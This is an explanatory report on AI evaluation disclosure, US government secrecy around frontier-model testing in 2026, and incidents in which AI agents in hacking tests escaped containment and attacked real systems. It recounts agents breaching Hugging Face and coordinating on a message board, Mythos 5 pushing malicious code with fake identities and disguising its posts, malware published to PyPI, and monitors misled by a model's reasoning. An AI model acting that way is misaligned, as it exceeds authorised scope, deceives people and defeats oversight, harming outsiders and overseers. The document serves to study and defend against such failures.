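Many of the hackers on Bugtraq would have objected to most of this secrecy, because they thought vendors fixed flaws only when the people who found them were free to publish. In March 2024 AI researchers asked for similar freedom in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that developers' terms of service forbid much of what an independent tester has to do. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions breaks the same rule as a criminal who does so, and the company can sue either of them or close their accounts. Midjourney had repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

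Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such testing, and an independent body would decide who qualified or hear appeals. Some companies already gave selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues objected that a company could favour people unlikely to criticise it. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposals.

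*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would describe a flaw on a standard form, developers would run disclosure programmes that covered more than conventional security, and a central body would pass reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed.

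In 2023 a group from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The group told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later, which it described as the standard disclosure period. One member, Nicholas Carlini, had trained in computer security. This is a fairly clear case of people bringing a custom they knew from security into AI research.

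Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to some academic research on model safety. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited hackers for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got past its biology safeguards on all ten of its test questions, but entrants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings, so the bounty did not include the right to publish.

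The law also protects conventional security research better than other kinds of testing. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the 1986 hacking law for good-faith research into security flaws. It is less clear that that policy covers testing a model for bias. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request for an exemption for AI red teaming, partly because the obstacles to this work came from companies' terms of service, which its exemptions can't override.

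### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to set up within 60 days a system for testing the most advanced models. They had to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, but the order didn't put the department in charge of any part of the system.

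Under the order, a developer that is about to finish a model that is good at hacking can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials then measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether that ability is above the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which the government helps to choose. The order sets no date for public release and rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

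The 30 days in the executive order are a maximum, counted back from the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. News reports often described them as a wait before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump cancelled its signing a few hours beforehand because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

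The order uses two of the four kinds of secrecy. Classification protects the government's benchmark, and nondisclosure requirements protect the developer's model when officials have access to it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn its own score. The order doesn't mention a public report.

The order also requires a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair, with the NSA among the agencies consulted. This is much closer to coordinated disclosure. The order doesn't mention the 2017 rules that let the government keep a flaw secret for its own use, so it is unclear whether they apply to flaws the clearinghouse finds.

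Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that the scheme was less voluntary than it looked. Breaking Defense quotes his complaint that a company can refuse to join but "can't decline the label", and can't see or contest the benchmark behind it. The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so a reluctant company could probably delay the label until release, when the agency could test the model like any other customer. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers, insurers or other agencies might treat a labelled model differently.

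### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it tested while the government implemented the executive order. One of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could keep testing and share its results within the government. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, some of whom said that officials disagreed about the order because it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

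CAISI had not been especially open before June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models but didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

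Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt on 26 June. His letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser appears in the Office of Senator Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In it, he praised the NSA's expertise and said he wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. He argued that published evaluations help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about insecure models in its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would still let officials withhold the most sensitive findings.

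### A framework nobody could read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework still hadn't been released on 10 September. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require the voluntary framework to be secret.

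Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued several agencies for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon produced 132 pages. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus received a copy, found very little in it, and called the framework only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, which prints the first page as a sample). Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

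Meanwhile, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't say which companies were taking part or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. He could equally have meant access for testing models under the new programme or for using them in the agency's own work. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president had told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

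The NSA therefore has two interests in the same test. A high score shows both that a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands and that it would be useful to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was using Mythos to test American military defences and to see how well it identified weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Outsiders who suspected the agency of favouring a model it wanted to use would have no way to check, though having both interests doesn't mean that it would bend its results.

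### Three directors and a new name

CAISI had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. But Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had just become director of NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

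By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. White House officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Its regular budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the AI Security Institute's.

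The new name didn't change the centre's legal position. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. Unclassified only means that disclosure wouldn't break secrecy law, so an official can still decide not to publish. That decision is harder to challenge than classification because no published rule explains it.

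### What CAISI has published since June

By early December NIST had listed five new publications from the centre since the halt. It is therefore too strong to say that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", as an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put it.

| Released in 2026 | Publication | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
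| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, with the AI Security Institute | Moonshot AI, China |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability | Z.ai, China |
| After the renaming | Advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation | None |
| After the renaming | Draft advice on measuring how much AI improves people's performance | None |

All three evaluations concern Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, while the best American models, which the assessment doesn't name, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 never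 managed to run code of its choice using any of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser; the best American models did so with an average of 20.

The US government has therefore said that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out which. Even before the halt, CAISI had published little about individual American models. The last full evaluation of one in NIST's list is a joint US-British test of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. In September 2025 CAISI also described flaws it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix. The halt mainly prevented reports that might have followed as the models became more dangerous.

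Politics could explain the pattern, since reports that Chinese models trail American ones support the administration's message. There are also practical explanations. CAISI gets early access to American models through agreements with their developers, who expect confidentiality. It has no such agreement with Z.ai. Keeping results on open models secret would also achieve little, because anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests. Defense One reported that the White House had left open-weight models out of the new testing programme.

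The centre has apparently withheld some findings about Chinese models too. Khanna complained in August that it was refusing to publish what it had found about how they manipulate content. If he was right, the centre's decisions about what to publish did not depend only on whether a finding embarrassed China.

### When secrecy helps

A detailed test report can help attackers. Criminals can use a jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and an exploit for a real product until its users install the fix. Even a short summary can help them. The Kimi K3 assessment states that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so criminals who read it learn which model to choose. But network defenders also learn what to expect, and criminals could have discovered the weakness themselves in an afternoon.

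Secrecy also keeps a test usable. Published tasks can end up in training data, as contest solutions do, and a developer could train a model to do badly on those tasks. Early in 2024 the AI Security Institute said that it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Publishing the scores and the threshold would not create these problems as long as the tasks stayed private.

Some tests depend on knowledge that the government can't release. The NNSA's work is the clearest case, but the NSA could make a similar argument about hacking, since publishing its benchmark tasks would reveal any unpublished attack methods they include. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) is hostile to the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

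### The cost of a hidden threshold

Hickok objects that the people affected can't learn what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. These people include small AI companies, journalists, university researchers and many of the security staff who protect power stations and banks. Drug approval and car safety also involve confidential information, but the government publishes the criteria, and courts can review the records afterwards. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to its auditors.

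Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks and a model qualifies by solving at least 20. A model with a true success rate of 45% is below the threshold, but it would still solve 20 or more by luck nearly a third of the time. A developer told only the verdict would have no grounds for objecting and might not realise that luck had played a part. Knowing the number of tasks and the threshold would let it ask for a longer test.

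The NSA's dual role makes such mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement because the agency's director helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the benchmark independently. Their staff already have clearances and secure buildings, so this would add a check without publishing any secrets. The centres don't rely on AI companies for money, but many are funded mainly by the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, so they would find it easier to point out a statistical error than to tell the department that its whole approach was wrong.

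The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This proposal is easier to defend, because a list of qualifications wouldn't reveal how to attack anything. A company with early access to a powerful model can repair its systems before its competitors can, so firms that miss out have good reason to ask how the government chose its partners.

A decision based on undisclosed evidence can be very disruptive, as one was in June. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, citing a national security concern that it didn't explain. The controls covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter*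 (2026). The department lifted the last controls 18 days later. According to the letter, the concern turned out to be a narrow jailbreak.

The controls didn't come from the new benchmark, and according to the letter, the concern may have been real. But customers lost a product and couldn't compare the danger with the downsides of removing it. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's work had little influence on the outcome. Politicians can more easily ignore an unpublished evaluation because outsiders can't point out that they ignored it.

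The arguments for secrecy are strongest for working jailbreaks, unpublished exploits and benchmark tasks, and much weaker for the size of the test, the general basis of the threshold and the list of models above it. A government can publish success rates, costs and the limits of a test without publishing the attacks, as the AI Security Institute has done in its reports. Nothing comparable was available for the NSA's benchmark.

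### Whose secrecy?

Britain offers some evidence that former intelligence officials did not bring this secrecy with them. Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, ran the AI Security Institute from autumn 2025 until August 2026. During that time the institute published its results for Mythos Preview. In July it also reported that all five leading models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their newest models credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found none, or it may not have been free to let the companies mention them.

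Beaumont is only one director, and may have withheld things that outsiders don't know about. Still, Beaumont's intelligence career evidently didn't stop the institute from publishing embarrassing results about powerful companies.

The American halt came from people with different careers. Cairncross is a lawyer who had held senior posts in the Republican Party and run a foreign aid agency. Burns had been an AI researcher and Raman an engineer. The order that Trump signed includes the word "classified", so classification didn't have to come from the habits of the NSA's staff. On the public evidence, presidential policy explains the halt much better than the arrival of former spies does.

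Intelligence officials could still have shaped that policy. The White House hasn't published the advice it received, and Defense One described months of internal debate about the NSA's role. The choice of agency also mattered, because the NSA's staff would probably handle a test as they handle their other work, while NIST's staff are used to publishing standards and asking for comments. But that influence came from an institution the president chose, not from people who changed jobs.

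The administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but reversed this in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The institute can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. If the companies had complied with the request for long, the institute would have had no pre-release results on American models to publish.

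## Tests that reached real targets, July to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Irregular and the AI Security Institute (AISI) all had to explain how their tests of AI models' hacking ability had gone wrong. Some of the models had attacked computers or people outside the tests.

A penetration tester's rules of engagement are meant to prevent this by specifying the permitted targets, the forbidden actions, who monitors the test and how to stop it. Each of the three AI tests lacked some of these protections.

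### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't plan to release on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The agents could install software through an OpenAI-hosted package service. OpenAI explained in an August technical report that they used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet.

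Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside the company's systems, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

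OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These estimates come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and the safety research group Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI said they were looking for the answers. Keeping the answers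 off other companies' servers would remove much of the motive if OpenAI is right, but would make little difference if Wijk and colleagues are.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm went off and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

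### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular, whose founders came from Israeli military technology units, had built a scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers normally check that the company names they invent aren't already in use, but this time they missed a little-known website with the same name, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Internet access was also on by mistake. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models targeted the real site.

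One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, couldn't reach the fictional target, so it searched the internet, found the website with the same name and broke in, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, whereas the building society's testers had stopped once they had a list of tables.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic doesn't name the partner, but its account of the Opus 4.7 incident matches Irregular's. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public store where most Python programmers get code, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model broke into other companies' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. In January,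 an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't.

Irregular gave the models the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Anthropic objected that none of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because a prompt can name a target without setting limits on the attack. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because the site was reachable and the name matched. The prompts also wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. A human tester who had been assured that everything within reach was a replica might have made the same mistake, at least at first.

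Irregular played down what the incident revealed about the models, arguing that the website had poor security and most leading models could have broken in. That is a reasonable point about capability, but it doesn't explain why a model that had identified the company as real never checked whether it had permission.

### AISI's July runs

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

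In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

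One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The runs therefore weren't independent, so Mythos 5's rate of nine in 43 (21%) is only a rough guide to how often it would do this elsewhere.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with the partner's tests, where access came from a misconfiguration. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid outsiders or social engineering, because until then it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It described open internet access and disabled safeguards as common practice in frontier evaluations.

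| Test | Named targets | Forbidden actions | Live supervision | Stop procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An assigned program for each task | Network blocks, but only a short, generic system prompt | Alarms in June and July; senior responders missed the significance of the message board | Staff could stop the run, and in June advised against it |
| Irregular | A fictional company and its internal addresses | No statement of which systems were in scope, according to Anthropic | Reviewers found the attacks afterwards | One model tried to abort its task and couldn't |
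| AISI | A simulated network | Nothing about contacting outsiders or deceiving people | General security monitoring only | All runs ended within an hour of the alarm |

All three organisations gave their agents a target. The clearest gap was in the limits on what the agents could do to reach it. Human testers already observe many limits because they know that breaking into a stranger's computer is a crime and could end their careers. A penetration tester who finds no way in can also report that and still get paid, whereas an agent on an impossible capture-the-flag task scores zero.

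Impossible tasks were a factor at AISI too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its intended task. But AISI doesn't think this fully explains the misbehavior, because agents sometimes misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

### Why testers accepted the risk

Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Irregular argued that threat scenarios are less realistic without controlled internet access, and AISI wanted to match what a capable human attacker could do. OpenAI had tried roughly the alternative, giving agents a store of approved software instead, but the agents used the store to get out of the test environment.

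All three organisations wanted to measure maximum capability, which added to the risk. They ran models without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and found that agents given more time were more likely to end up on the message board.

Deadlines made supervision harder. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run thousands of simulations or more. If it ran 5,000, spending ten minutes reading each log would take about 833 hours, or nearly 12 people reading without a break for three days. Ten minutes would also allow only a quick skim, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each contained 10 to 34 hours of active work.

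Irregular also found that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a tester who ran 1,000 simulations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no incident, and one who ran 5,000 would have about a 61% chance. It would take about 30,000 simulations, the total if six customers each ordered 5,000, to have a 95% chance of at least one incident.

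Low incident rates also make automatic monitoring harder. If one run in 10,000 contains a real incident, a monitor that catches every incident but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real incident. Irregular's monitors probably face a worse problem, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make.

But the low average covers many scenarios, and the incident Irregular described came from just one, which had a badly chosen company name and an open internet connection. The rate within that scenario must have been higher, so the average is less reassuring than it seems. The testers could have found the fault without running any simulations, by searching for the company's name again and testing whether the sandbox could reach the internet.

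AISI had weighed the danger of internet access against the benefits with earlier models in mind, and it accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider that judgement as models improved.

### How the testers responded

Security work also limited the damage. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began checking the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alarm, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. An evaluation team without security colleagues might not have noticed the traffic until it read the logs.

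AISI then contacted GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached. AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

OpenAI's responders followed security custom as well. They preserved evidence, cancelled stolen credentials and, on 6 July, privately reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of the package software. But they treated the agents' behaviour mainly as a server flaw. They repaired the server and let the tests resume, although the agents still had the same impossible tasks and tendency to break out. Someone who studied model behaviour might have asked why hundreds of agents were attacking a package service.

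The organisations took very different lengths of time to discover what had happened.

| Tests | Attacks on outsiders | Testers realised | First public account | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 26 August |
| Partner's tests of Anthropic's models | From January, at the earliest | By 30 July for three incidents; August for the fourth | 30 July | 9 September |
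| AISI's cyber ranges | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 23 October |

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when it announced the break-in on 16 July, but it did not know who was responsible, The Decoder reported. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its data. Three days later OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the attackers, told Hugging Face, and published the news within a day.

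OpenAI was therefore slow to detect the incident but disclosed it quickly, and its early accounts gave little detail. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, a contrast that Forlini (2026) complained about in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI gave more details on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Its 37-page report, covered by Fortune (2026), followed three weeks later and mentioned the advice not to stop the June run, an awkward detail that the company could have left out.

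Irregular waited for its customers to publish first, out of respect for their disclosure processes, as is normal for a security contractor. As a result, the company with the best view across several developers published last. Its statement omits the website's name, the dates of the attacks and the number of runs that reached real systems.

AISI told the public within a week and published a technical report at the same time. It admitted that it had deliberately enabled internet access and lacked suitable monitoring. It also warned that it could not yet be certain when the agents had understood that their actions were real.

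Anthropic made mistakes in its first disclosure because it moved quickly. It had used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew its initial view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. That view had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

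### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and a three-person METR team spent six days at the company's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit but invited the team back after it raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The team received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, along with the messages from the board.

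METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The logs were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read much of them, and they described the agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. So METR could explain what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it couldn't judge the decision to let the June run continue.

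OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. A penetration tester who hopes for repeat business faces a similar temptation, but usually writes for the client, while METR was also writing for the public.

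Before its inquiry at OpenAI, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Its later agreement with Anthropic was broader. It covered an initial eight weeks, gave METR access to transcripts from outside the incident dates, and allowed staff to share confidential information. AISI also agreed to share its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

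### Did the model know?

Mythos 5 had often written during the AISI runs that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the fault lay mostly with the test. AISI and Anthropic separately examined whether it did and published their findings on 23 October.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the model submitted its malicious code. They condensed its work so far into a summary, as agents routinely do when their history grows too long. They then added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. In some trials they let the model continue while another program simulated every response, so nothing reached a real computer. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

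With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it attacked in every trial when allowed to continue. Its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such files too.

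Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions in six of the seven models they compared, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. The result also depended partly on how they worded the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

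Anthropic had reached a similar view of the PyPI incident in September, after its own experiments with edited transcripts. It found that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and called this biased reasoning. In that incident, however, the model stopped once the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the attacks on outsiders in AISI's tests. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summed up the assessment's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty.

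These experiments also help to show whether written rules would have worked. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 pieces of evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials, but it had attacked in every trial without it. A summary is an unusual place for such an order, so a rule in the original instructions might have worked better. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' propensity to attack out-of-scope systems fell more than 100-fold when they had the software and instructions that customers use. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation.

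Leaving out the rules was therefore a serious mistake, since they take only a few lines to write. But a rule that fails 12% of the time, or even 1%, would still allow many attacks across thousands of runs.

### Containment or alignment?

Irregular's and AISI's agents couldn't have reached anyone without an internet connection, so the case for blaming containment is simple there. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. AISI (2026) likewise says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

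This explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, because the company had tried to isolate its agents and they found unknown flaws in the barrier. Better barriers would have helped, but no tester can promise that a barrier has no flaws left, as the tiger teams learned with shared computers in the 1970s. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

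The models' conduct also mattered in all three cases. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in about 3% of its runs and Mythos 5 in about 21%, although they had much the same opportunity. Some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was out of scope. In Anthropic's simulated copy of a broken hacking test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Differences this large are hard to attribute to the test environment alone.

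These incidents were failures of both the test environment and the model, made worse by tasks that agents couldn't complete legitimately. It makes sense to start with the environment, because a tester can fix it much sooner than a developer can fix the model. The model still needs fixing, though, because customers will later use the same models and won't be able to run them in a sealed environment.

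Poor alignment can also weaken supervision. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. A human supervisor on a penetration test would have the same problem with a tester who wrongly believed that a stranger's server belonged to the client.

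### Rules of engagement for agents

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had also put in place much of what was missing in July. It had tightened control over internet access, which staff must now justify for each test, and begun monitoring tests as they run. It had also reviewed how it designs tests, having promised extra checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

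OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now wants several independent controls, all of which an agent would have to defeat to escape, and plans to use its own AI agents to keep attacking its defences. It is also centralising incident response. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It has also added a deliberately broken hacking test, with no permitted solution, to its pre-release checks. The test measures propensity, in an area where evaluators had mostly measured capability.

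Irregular plans to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's set-up and assumptions, and to recheck invented names before every run because someone can register a new website at any time. It has also promised a white paper on best practice, including standards for internet access.

Governments have also started to write guidance. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to develop shared practices with companies and other technical bodies, but doesn't seek to make them compulsory. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, has published advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

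In November the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA and GCHQ, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, give it as few permissions as possible, and use credentials that expire quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, and recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown. OpenAI's staff could have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June but did not, so testers also need to agree in advance which events should end a run.
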